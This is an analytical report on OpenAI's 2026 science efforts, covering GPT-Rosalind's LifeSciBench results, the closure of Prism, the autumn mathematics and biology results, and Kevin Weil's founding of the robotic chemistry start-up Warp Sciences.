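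*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence for the specialised model. It describes 750 tasks by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or drug industry. In one task, the model receives data on gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour and must recommend one or two targeted therapies for the patient. It earns points for identifying the cell types and possible drug targets, and for acknowledging that one of the drugs is not yet an established treatment for this cancer. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

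GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the 750 tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5, 23.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20.7% for GPT-5.4 and 13.0% for Grok 4.3. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was 10.4 points, more than four times the standard error of about 2.4 points, even if the two results are treated as separate samples. Luck in the choice of tasks is therefore very unlikely to explain the lead.

GPT-Rosalind's improvement over GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the kind of task. On tasks with only text, its pass rate was 45.1%, about 15 points above GPT-5.5's. On tasks with attached files or web links, it was 28.1%, only about six points above GPT-5.5's. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind also did badly when it had to produce an exact answer, passing 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers. Exactness matters because a biologist who orders a DNA sequence with one wrong letter may have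 to repeat the experiment.

These results also cast doubt on GPT-Rosalind's gains in designing DNA for cloning, which OpenAI had singled out in April as the model's most notable improvement. On LifeSciBench, which includes similar work, the newer GPT-Rosalind was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at designing DNA constructs. GPT-5.5 may have caught up with the April model, or the improvement on CloningQA's 14 tasks may have been partly luck.

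OpenAI's involvement is the main reason for caution about LifeSciBench. Outside scientists wrote the tasks and marking schemes, and 453 others reviewed them, but OpenAI paid for the work and chose which models to compare, leaving out Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that it uses the benchmark to guide GPT-Rosalind's development. Developers who repeatedly check a model against one test tend to improve it more on that test than on the work the test represents. Liu and colleagues themselves advise readers to consider OpenAI's role when interpreting the results.

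Jiao told Buntz that GPT-5.5 also marked the answers. A model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, which could have helped both OpenAI models against Gemini and Grok. This bias is less likely to explain GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5, because it should have helped GPT-5.5's own answers at least as much. As a check, Liu and colleagues had independent experts mark a sample of answers.

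OpenAI reported different LifeSciBench scores two weeks apart. On 3 June, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.8%. By 17 June, the reported pass rates were much lower and the gap between the models had more than doubled. OpenAI may have changed the tasks, the marking or the definition of a pass. GPT-Rosalind ranked above GPT-5.5 both times, but the size of its lead is less certain than the standard error suggests.

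Outside testing would help to show how well GPT-Rosalind performs. Jiao said in June that OpenAI would put parts of LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench on independent leaderboards that all the main laboratories could use. OpenAI later gave 50 unpublished GeneBench-Pro problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A harder successor to BixBench requires models to reproduce a published study's analysis from the raw data. Edison Scientific tried 13 general models on 20 of these tasks, and the best average score was 0.48. GPT-Rosalind is harder for outsiders to test than those models, because only members of approved organisations can use it.

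### What the scores mean for Weil's exit

The April scores gave OpenAI's leaders little reason to think that a specialised science model was far ahead of their general ones. This fits a decision to move scientists into the teams that train the general models. But the leaders evidently still saw some use in specialised models, since they released a better GPT-Rosalind seven weeks later.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on Thursday, and Weil left on Friday. He may have waited for the launch before leaving, or OpenAI may have waited for it before announcing the break-up. Either is possible regardless of how far GPT-Rosalind outscored GPT-5.4, so the scores can't explain the timing.

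## What OpenAI did with its science work afterwards

In April, OpenAI told reporters that its science work would continue inside other teams, while much of the press coverage suggested that the company was dropping science as a distraction. By December 2026, OpenAI's conduct fitted its own account much better, although Prism's users had some reason to disagree. If OpenAI had been giving up on science, it would probably have left GPT-Rosalind without updates, moved its biologists to other work and closed Prism with nothing to replace it. Other teams would have kept releasing models and results if the work had only moved, and Prism's functions would have appeared in Codex.

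### GPT-Rosalind after April

OpenAI kept developing GPT-Rosalind. With the June version, it added viewers for DNA sequences and protein structures to Codex, so that a biologist can look at a mutation while reading the model's comments on it. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk became a customer. Organisations without an enterprise contract could now use the model too, in a workspace that OpenAI managed.

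On 11 September, OpenAI took GPT-Rosalind out of research preview and made it available to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI had already been accepting applications from other countries since June, and customers still had to pass the trusted-access review. The bigger change was that OpenAI published prices, which took effect on 5 October.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $5 for every million tokens the model reads and $25 for every million it writes. A job in which the model read a million tokens, about as much text as eight or nine novels, and wrote 100,000 would cost $7.50. For a single job like this, most laboratories would find passing the review harder than paying the bill. OpenAI also set rates for a "GPT-6 Rosalind" on servers that meet US government security rules, so it evidently continued the specialised line with its next generation of general models.

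OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate Rosalind Academic Plan, through which academic laboratories at American universities can apply for access to the model. In April, OpenAI had offered the model only to business customers, which favoured drug companies. The academic plan partly corrects this, but universities outside the United States have no such plan.

OpenAI's published price for GPT-Rosalind is a better sign of commitment than the "long-term commitment" it announced in April. Customers who pay for a model and build their research around it expect the company to maintain it, and dropping it would annoy some of the world's largest drug makers. But GPT-Rosalind already had its own research and product leads when Weil left, so its survival is better evidence of OpenAI's interest in selling to the drug industry than of what happened to the mathematicians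 and physicists in his unit.

### Prism's slow closure

OpenAI took much longer to close Prism than the April reports suggested. The web application was still running in early December. OpenAI has set 1 January 2027 as its last day and advises users to export their projects before then. *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), from the Japanese software site 窓の杜, reports that OpenAI will delete the data after that date and has published a guide for moving to Codex.

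Prism will have run for just over eleven months, with its closure publicly known for more than eight of them. That is enough time for users to finish most papers already under way. Sora's users had less notice, as OpenAI closed the app about a month after the announcement.

It is less clear how much of Prism reached Codex. Judging by the migration guide, authors can at least continue their work there, and Codex could already edit LaTeX files. But in *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a Linux user listed functions that Codex lacked when run from a command line, including a live preview of the finished PDF, help with equations and references, a quick way to find the line that caused an error, and shared projects.

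The user had ChatGPT write the list, and the complaint concerned only the command-line version. OpenAI had promised Prism's functions for the desktop application, which may handle papers much better. The user's point about Linux is harder to answer, because many people in scientific computing use Linux and OpenAI released its new desktop application in July only for Windows and Mac. Prism ran in a web browser, so it worked on almost any computer.

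Co-authors may also lose the shared workspace Prism gave them. Moving a folder of LaTeX files to Codex preserves the paper, but doesn't by itself let authors at different universities edit it together.

### The superapp arrives in July

OpenAI released the superapp on 9 July under another name. It announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that it was merging the Codex application into a new ChatGPT desktop program with a built-in browser. The program also included ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a task such as turning a company's files into a presentation. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* also described ChatGPT, the new agent and Codex as "all in one place".

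This was close to the plan Simo had confirmed in March, except that OpenAI withdrew Atlas, its separate browser, and put a browser inside the ChatGPT app instead. PC Format's *OpenAI wyłącza jeden ze swoich głośnych produktów* (2026) gave the withdrawal date as 9 August, less than ten months after OpenAI launched Atlas.

OpenAI closed both Atlas, a web browser, and Prism, a tool for writing scientific papers, as separate products and tried to keep their functions in its main program. Prism's closure is therefore hard to read as a judgement on science in particular, because OpenAI was closing separate applications regardless of their purpose.

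Codex also began to spread beyond programming, as OpenAI had hoped. By July, more than five million people used it every week, and more than a million of them, about a fifth, used it for work other than software development. In March, The Decoder had thought such uses probably made up only a few per cent. OpenAI did not report how many of the million were scientists, so the figure doesn't show whether Codex suited Prism's users.

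### Mathematics in September and October

OpenAI published its best-known scientific result of the year on 8 September, less than five months after it dissolved the science unit. The result was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys these equations must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that the speed can become infinite in a finite time.

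*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of AI agents to work on the problem. OpenAI published the proof as an ordinary paper and as computer-checkable Lean code, which allowed a far stronger check than Weil's unit had for most of its case studies.

Mathematicians argued mainly about credit and about which question OpenAI had answered. Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck denied this for OpenAI at a press briefing (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). But he said the model had developed the proof over the preceding weekend, which was after Buckmaster believed OpenAI had heard about the work.

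OpenAI's proof also allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through what Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called a controversial loophole. The more natural question is whether a fluid can break down without such a force. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in November that it can, also with a lot of help from AI, as Terence Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

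On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the October results, mentioned in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), gives sharper estimates of how many prime numbers lie below a given number.

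About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People would have to check the other 400 or so. Only three manuscripts were withdrawn, but that count covers just one day, and few mathematicians could have worked through even one long proof by then.

With this release, OpenAI gave a rough idea of how often the model failed, which Weil's unit had never done. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them, though that figure depends on which problems OpenAI chose and what it counted as progress.

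On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Another was about how waves concentrate, and the third was about the mathematical foundations of the theory of quarks and gluons.

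OpenAI called these manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that others still had to work to understand. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would each organise a group of specialists to study one result, and it followed their advice on how to publish. This approach was much more careful than Weil's deleted post about the Erdős problems a year earlier.

### Biology and other sciences

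In biology, OpenAI used both its specialised and its general models. On 21 October it published *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, about its work with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, an American biomedical institute. The data came from experiments in which scientists disrupted genes in millions of mouse brain cells and recorded the effects. Thousands of agents running GPT-Rosalind divided up the data, compared the effects with the scientific literature and proposed biological mechanisms that might explain them. Newsroom America reports that they finished in 32 minutes.

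The agents produced ideas for experiments, so the value of the result depends on the experiments that follow. Biologists already have more hypotheses than they can test, so a system that adds thousands more in half an hour helps only if it also ranks them well. Scientists can judge the ranking only by testing hypotheses in the laboratory.

OpenAI tested its November protein work more directly. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how general-purpose GPT-6 models reasoned and wrote code to design new proteins, a task biologists usually give to specialised models. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. For each of the five targets, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the proteins designed to attach to it did so. About 11% of all the designs attached to their targets, according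 to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Attaching to a target is an early step towards a drug, and many proteins that do so have no useful effect.

General models did well in chemistry too. Working with the company Molecule.one, OpenAI reported in mid-2026 that a nearly autonomous system using GPT-5.4 had improved an important reaction for making drugs. When GPT-Rosalind launched, it had only narrowly beaten GPT-5.4, a general model.

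OpenAI also published stories about individual users. *Searching for distant planets with Astra* describes two amateur astronomers who used Codex and a GPT-6 model to look for the small dips in starlight that a passing planet causes. They found candidates in public data from NASA's Kepler and TESS telescopes, but professional astronomers would still have to confirm them. OpenAI's *Applied AI* lists similar accounts from September about quantum-computing experiments and a search for antimicrobial molecules. OpenAI selected these examples, as it did the unit's own case studies.

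### Who did the work

Most of these results are hard to trace to particular people. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) notes that OpenAI signs its AI-generated mathematics papers as a company. OpenAI credited the Navier–Stokes proof to "an internal OpenAI system". A former member of Weil's unit could have done much of the work on any one result without the public knowing.

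Bubeck is the clearest link between Weil's unit and the Navier–Stokes proof. He had worked alongside Weil from the start, and a year later he was defending the proof to reporters. But he had his own team throughout, so people from Weil's unit may not have worked on the proof. OpenAI already had people outside the unit who could do this kind of mathematics, which would have made the unit easier to dissolve.

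It is not known whether Alex Lupsasca, the unit's black hole physicist and an obvious person to ask, worked on any of the autumn's physics. The *Science* section of OpenAI's website lists a 15 November post on how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea about the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, into a detailed proof. Lupsasca kept his professorship at Vanderbilt when he joined, according to The Decoder, so he could have gone back to it full-time without anyone announcing that he had left.

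It is much better documented that the work continued in biology. Days after Weil left, OpenAI still described Joy Jiao as the leader of its life-sciences team. But her team may never have belonged to OpenAI for Science, in which case we can't infer anything from its survival about what happened to Weil's people.

### Who led science after Weil

OpenAI doesn't seem to have appointed a successor to Weil as head of science. Jiao led life sciences, and Bubeck often spoke for the company on mathematics. Mark Chen had overseen both Weil's unit and most of the teams that absorbed its staff. This arrangement fits Weil's word "decentralised".

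Simo left the senior leadership and became a part-time adviser on 9 July, the day OpenAI released the combined program she had announced in March. She wrote that her three-month medical leave had not gone as she had hoped and that her recovery would take longer than expected. OpenAI divided her responsibilities three ways, Stanciuc reports, and Greg Brockman kept product strategy, which he had taken over in April.

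Simo coined the phrase that the press used to explain the end of Weil's unit, but the policy did not depend on her. OpenAI finished merging its applications while she was on leave, withdrew Atlas after she stepped down, and set a closing date for Prism. Even if the break-up was mainly her idea, Brockman and Chen had several months to reverse it and did not.

### The national laboratories

Two weeks later, on 22 July, OpenAI announced a programme for scientists outside the company. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) sets out what it would contribute to the Genesis Mission, a project of the US Department of Energy that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade:

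- $4 million of access to Codex for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities, or about $2,000 each.
- $3 million of computing for two large research campaigns.
- A discount under which researchers could buy up to $10 million of computing for $2.5 million.
- Access to GPT-Rosalind for selected biologists at the laboratories.

One of the campaigns would look for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) that work at higher temperatures and practical pressures. The other would try to map which scientific problems AI can already solve from existing knowledge and data, and which still need new measurements. Such a map would have been useful to Weil's unit, which had published only selected successes.

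The programme built on the agreement OpenAI signed with the department during Weil's tenure. The company kept the partnership and put more money into it after dissolving the unit, which suggests it was not abandoning science.

The sums are small for OpenAI, however. If researchers used the whole discount, the three financial commitments would be worth $14.5 million at OpenAI's prices and would cost the company less than that. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than 3,000 times as much. It also had other reasons to be generous to the US government, which was a customer and was considering how to regulate AI. A few million dollars of credit can still change what a laboratory can do, but OpenAI could have afforded it without caring much about science.

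### Whether the break-up helped

OpenAI published more important science in the seven months after April than in the seven before. Its models also improved a great deal over the same period. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6, and its unreleased models were stronger still. Its leaders could cite the scientific results as proof that they were right to put scientists closer to the people who train the models, but a separate science unit using the same models would probably have produced more and better results too.

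Most of OpenAI's progress was probably due to better models and more computing power, since a rough comparison with its competitors suggests that AI-assisted mathematics was advancing quickly elsewhere too. Buckmaster and Alpöge went further than OpenAI on Navier–Stokes within eleven weeks, and OpenAI's internal reorganisation is unlikely to have helped them. The unit's own results were also getting stronger before April, from a modest bound in optimisation to a new formula in particle physics.

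OpenAI did not say in April how much computing power science would get. Its work in the autumn is some evidence that science was not left short, since it ran thousands of agents on a problem in pure mathematics and put another 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Scientists benefit from that computing power whatever OpenAI's motives, which went beyond science. A famous proof is excellent publicity for a general-purpose model, particularly before a share offering, and hard mathematics is a convenient way to test whether a model can reason.

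Proofs are much weaker evidence of how well OpenAI supported working scientists, which was the other half of Weil's plan. The Navier–Stokes proof does not directly help chemists, and a model that solves problems by itself may even leave some mathematicians with less to do.

OpenAI did less in this area until November. It gave biologists new tools in Codex and gave the national laboratories their credits, but it was closing the only product it had made for scientists in general. On 16 November, it expanded a programme to give 200,000 researchers worldwide free access to its best models, according to its science pages. In January, OpenAI had counted about 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, so the offer could cover a substantial minority of them.

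On the same day, OpenAI published a study of how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT and how productive they said they were. The study partly provides the measurement that Weil's unit never made. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and scientists who already use ChatGPT are likely to think well of it.

### Whether OpenAI still needed a science unit

With general models, OpenAI seems to have had little need for a separate unit to make discoveries. The results in mathematics came from an internal model that OpenAI could run on thousands of problems with little human help. Only months earlier, the unit's gluon result had still required a lot of preparation by physicists.

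The case against specialised models is weaker. A general model can now design proteins that bind to their targets in the laboratory, yet OpenAI still made a GPT-6 version of Rosalind. One likely reason is that drug companies need answers to some of the biology questions that OpenAI trains its public models to refuse. As long as that is true, OpenAI will have a use for a separate model restricted to approved customers, even if its general models know just as much.

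OpenAI may have had a greater need for people who can explain and check results than it did in April. When a model writes 722 papers at once, somebody has to find out which are right, which matter and what they mean. In October the company had to ask outside academics to organise this work. The academics were much the same kind of people Weil had set out to hire in 2025.

In November OpenAI started a science blog, where researchers would describe their methods, including how to check the work and "where a method falls short", according to OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*. The blog suggests that OpenAI saw some use in gathering its science in one place again, at least for the public, though a blog costs little and does not replace a team with its own staff and budget. In its closure notice for Prism, OpenAI invites users to learn more about "OpenAI for science", which by then was the name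 of a page on the company's website.

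## What the three executives did next

By early December 2026, Weil was the only one of the three with a publicly known new job. He runs Warp Sciences, a start-up that plans to use robots for part of the chemistry behind new drugs. The company is weak evidence of why he left, since he could have resigned to start it or thought of it only after losing his unit.

### Peebles and Narayanan

There appears to be no public report of what Peebles did after leaving OpenAI. A job building video models for a competitor would have suggested that he left to continue the work OpenAI had stopped. Without such news, his farewell note is still the best evidence of why he left.

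No new job for Narayanan seems to have become public either. Seven months without such news fits his plan to spend time with his parents in India slightly better than a plan to join a rival, since news of such a senior hire usually gets out. But he could be working on something privately, as Weil was over the summer.

### Weil between April and October

Weil's first notable appearance to be published after he left OpenAI was a talk to start-up founders, *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (Weil, 2026), which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted on 26 June. He may well have recorded it before 17 April, while he was still at OpenAI. The firm described him as OpenAI's former vice-president of science, but a newsletter from its start-up programme, a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*, described him as still holding that post.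 Weil also said "we" when he explained how OpenAI uses its models.

Weil told the founders that the science of the future would involve robotic laboratories and "reinforcement learning loops that go through the real world". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. In his version, the model reasons, runs simulations, sends its best experiment to a laboratory and learns from the results. Robots could run these experiments 24 hours a day.

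Weil also told an audience of founders that there had never been a better time for start-ups. Neither account of the talk mentions a company of his own, so the remark is weak evidence that he was tempted to found one, even if he was still at OpenAI at the time.

In July Weil joined the board of Stoke Space, which builds reusable rockets. A board seat is part-time, so it shows little about his plans. The first sign of a new company came on 12 August, when *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) reported that he wanted to raise at least $150 million for an AI science start-up, at a valuation of at least $750 million.

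Sunil credited TechCrunch with the detail that Weil had pitched the start-up as a way to gather scientific data for AI models. He linked to TechCrunch's 17 April story about Weil's exit, which would mean that Weil already had the idea on the day he left. More likely, Sunil linked to the wrong story. He also got the date of the exit wrong, writing that Weil left OpenAI "last year". The pitch is therefore good evidence of Weil's plans in August but not in April.

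Warp Sciences announced its launch on 22 October with $215 million from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Stanciuc reports a valuation of $865 million including the new money, so the investors received about a quarter of the company. Weil is chief executive. His co-founders are DJ Patil, the first chief data scientist of the United States; Manohar Paluri, a former vice-president at Meta; and Solomon Reisberg, who led medicinal chemistry at Terremoto Biosciences.

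### How Warp makes its money

Warp plans to make and test molecules for other companies, starting with a stage of drug development called lead optimisation. "We're not developing drugs of our own," the company said, as quoted in *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery* (Kumar, 2026).

By this stage, a drug company has found a molecule, called the lead, that has a useful effect on a target in the body. The lead usually has faults, such as acting too weakly, breaking down too fast or causing side effects. Chemists therefore make and test variants of it, each with a small change. Fixing one fault can easily create another, so they often go through hundreds or thousands of versions. The company then picks the best one to develop further.

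A medicinal chemist working by hand can spend weeks making a few variants, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), an article on an investment website. Drugmakers have long sent the work to faster, cheaper Chinese contractors, especially WuXi AppTec. The article also cites a 2024 survey by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, in which 74% of 124 biotech companies had contracts with Chinese providers. But the survey covered preclinical and clinical services in general, so it does not show how many companies bought this kind of chemistry.

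American politics has made these contracts riskier. The BIOSECURE Act, signed in December 2025, restricts federal contracts and grants involving biotech companies that the government considers a concern. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list of companies linked to China's military, though a judge blocked the listing in August. Weil told Bloomberg that some drugmakers also worried about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors.

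Warp wants to bring the work to a fully automated laboratory in the United States. At its launch it had about 20 staff, a laboratory in South San Francisco, and some robotic arms and AI chips. Chemists will carry out the first customer projects while wearing cameras and pressure-sensing gloves. Warp will use the recordings to teach its robots the same tasks, and they will gradually take over more of the work.

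The experiments also produce data about chemistry, such as which reactions worked and how each new molecule behaved. Warp plans to train AI models on these results to help design later experiments. Customers would pay for their molecules and, in effect, for the training data. However, Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*, reports that customers will keep control of their drug programmes. Some may not want Warp to train models on secret results that could later help a competitor.

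### Why chemistry is hard to automate

Robots are good at repeating one movement with similar objects, which chemists rarely do. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery* that a laboratory robot has to handle thick and thin liquids, sensitive reagents and reactions with unpredictable yields. When a reaction fails or residue fouls a vessel, a person has to step in, and the cost quickly reduces the savings from automation. Nexithon Technologies notes that equipment also drifts out of adjustment.

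Small failure rates add up because many molecules need several reactions in a row. For example, if each of five steps worked 90% of the time, all five would work only about 59% of the time. An experienced chemist may notice early that something looks wrong and rescue the batch. A robot can do this only if it has the right sensors and a model that can interpret their readings.

The data may also be less useful than Warp hopes. Norrsken VC's *The new infrastructure for molecular creation* explains the firm's investment in Onepot, another company that automates chemical synthesis. It claims that most synthesis projects fail at the first attempt, and that knowledge often does not transfer even when a reaction works. Norrsken has a motive to make traditional chemistry look bad. If its claims are right, Warp has both an opportunity and a problem. Chemists have little data on what didn't work, so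 a laboratory that records every failure would have a rare dataset. But if results from one customer's molecules do little to improve a model's predictions for the next customer's, the model will improve slowly however many experiments the robots run. Warp would need many different customers to overcome this, and it had not named any at its launch.

O'Shei expects cost to be decisive because Warp has to compete with people doing the work by hand in lower-wage countries. Warp has raised more than $10 million per employee, so it can afford some years of losses while it finds out whether it can compete.

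These difficulties may also explain why OpenAI would not have wanted such a laboratory in April. It was closing products to concentrate on ChatGPT and Codex, and a chemistry laboratory would have needed buildings, equipment and specialist staff for years before it did much to improve a model.

### Whether Weil had the idea before he left

Weil may have left OpenAI to get laboratory data that the company lacked, which would fit well with his explanation of Warp. He told Bloomberg that frontier AI was not yet changing Warp's field the way it had changed software engineering and mathematics, because the field depended so much on experiments. "The models need to see that data," he said.

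He had been interested in automated laboratories since at least January, when he discussed them in an interview two days after launching Prism. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil on AI solving open math problems* (2026), he called robotic laboratories "100% likely". He expected scientists to work in ordinary offices, managing hypotheses and experimental designs while machines ran the experiments. He said OpenAI planned to work with existing laboratories rather than build its own, because science was too broad for any one company to cover.

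By January, Weil had publicly described the kind of laboratory he would later try to build and said that OpenAI did not intend to build one. If he already wanted to run one himself, he had a reason to leave. Within weeks, OpenAI also connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory for its protein experiments, so he saw first-hand what a model could do with fresh data.

However, that project also shows that OpenAI could get experimental data through a partner. Weil presented partnerships as a sensible policy, not as a limit he resented, and in March he was still talking about building more tools for scientists at OpenAI. There is no public evidence that he asked for a laboratory and was turned down. An AI company can also set up its own laboratory if its leaders want one. Phelan (2026), in *While Issuing Warnings About AI-Made Bioweapons, Anthropic Quietly Set Up an AI-Run*, relayed a Reuters report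 in September that Anthropic had set up a biology laboratory in which its model Claude was to guide robots through experiments.

Weil was launching Warp when he made his October remarks, which further weakens them as evidence of why he resigned in April. The company sells laboratory work, so in explaining why it should exist, he naturally stressed how much AI models need such work.

It is also possible that he settled on Warp only after OpenAI dissolved his unit. Almost 17 weeks passed between his exit and the first report of his fundraising. That would be quick for inventing a new kind of business, but other companies were already doing something similar. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) describes Lila Sciences, which was building laboratories to test its models' hypotheses and was already valued at about $1.23 billion. Three months later,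 Medra raised $52 million for what it said would be one of the largest autonomous laboratories in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025). By April 2026, a well-known executive looking for his next job could see that investors were willing to fund such companies.

Paluri's move also suggests that Warp took shape after April. He announced only in September that he was leaving Meta and joined the founding team later, Ramesh reports. He and Weil could have agreed on this months earlier, but the team was evidently still incomplete in the summer.

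Weil did not say in the launch coverage when he had the idea. His interest in robotic laboratories clearly came before his exit, but the first public sign of a company appeared in August. He may have been thinking about such laboratories for months without planning to leave, until the break-up gave him less reason to stay. In that case, both the data and the break-up would have contributed. The date he first approached Reisberg would be better evidence than his public statements, because Warp could hardly have planned a chemistry business without a chemist.

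Weil's work at Warp, a contract laboratory for drug companies, makes it less likely that he left because he disliked OpenAI's turn towards business customers. His unit at OpenAI had worked largely with academics in mathematics and physics, and Prism was free. At Warp he sells to the same industry that OpenAI was targeting with GPT-Rosalind. He may still have objected to losing his team or his independence.

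### Sarah Friar's investment

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was one of Warp's individual investors. OpenAI had announced her appointment and Weil's on the same day in 2024. Her investment suggests that she still thought well of him and did not see Warp as a serious competitor. The two companies' products could work together, since GPT-Rosalind can suggest changes to a molecule and Warp can make the new versions.

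This is only weak evidence that Weil and OpenAI parted amicably. Friar was investing as an individual and may simply have expected to make money. She ran finance, so her opinion of Weil shows little about how he got on with Mark Chen or Sam Altman, who were more likely to have decided what happened to his unit. Even an amicable parting would not show who wanted it, because a company can stay on good terms with someone whose job it has abolished.

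### Two other researchers who left for science

Liam Fedus left OpenAI in March 2025. He had led research there on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Like Weil, he had studied physics, and he wrote when he left that he wanted to apply AI to it. He co-founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials scientist from Google DeepMind. The company is building laboratories in which AI proposes new materials and robots make and test them. It raised $300 million in 2025.

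Fedus is the closest parallel to Weil, and his case somewhat supports the idea that laboratory data drew Weil away. Fedus left for this kind of work about six months before OpenAI for Science existed, so its break-up played no part in his decision. The parallel is limited, though, because OpenAI had no unit devoted to science when Fedus left, while Weil was running one.

Miles Wang, a researcher on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team, left after the break-up. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he was in talks to raise about $200 million for a drug-discovery company at a $2 billion valuation. Lightspeed, which later led Warp's funding, was discussing leading this round too. Wang disputed the figures and the description of his company but offered no corrections.

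Two unnamed sources told TechCrunch that Wang's company might look for new uses for approved drugs and for drugs that had failed in earlier trials. It could start with existing data, so it might need a new laboratory much less than Warp or Periodic Labs do. If the sources were right, Wang's exit does little to support the theory that people leave OpenAI to get experimental data.

The talks show how quickly a former OpenAI employee could attract money in 2026. If investors were willing to discuss a $2 billion valuation for a company with no name or product, Weil could have raised his $215 million without having planned Warp before April.

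Three cases cannot establish why people leave OpenAI for science, especially when they were chosen because all three men did so. A fair test would also count researchers who wanted laboratory data and stayed, and those who left to do something else. The three men may also have been drawn by the money available for AI science companies, which could attract people from anywhere in the industry. Paluri left Meta after 14 years for the same start-up as Weil, and nothing OpenAI did to its science unit explains his decision.
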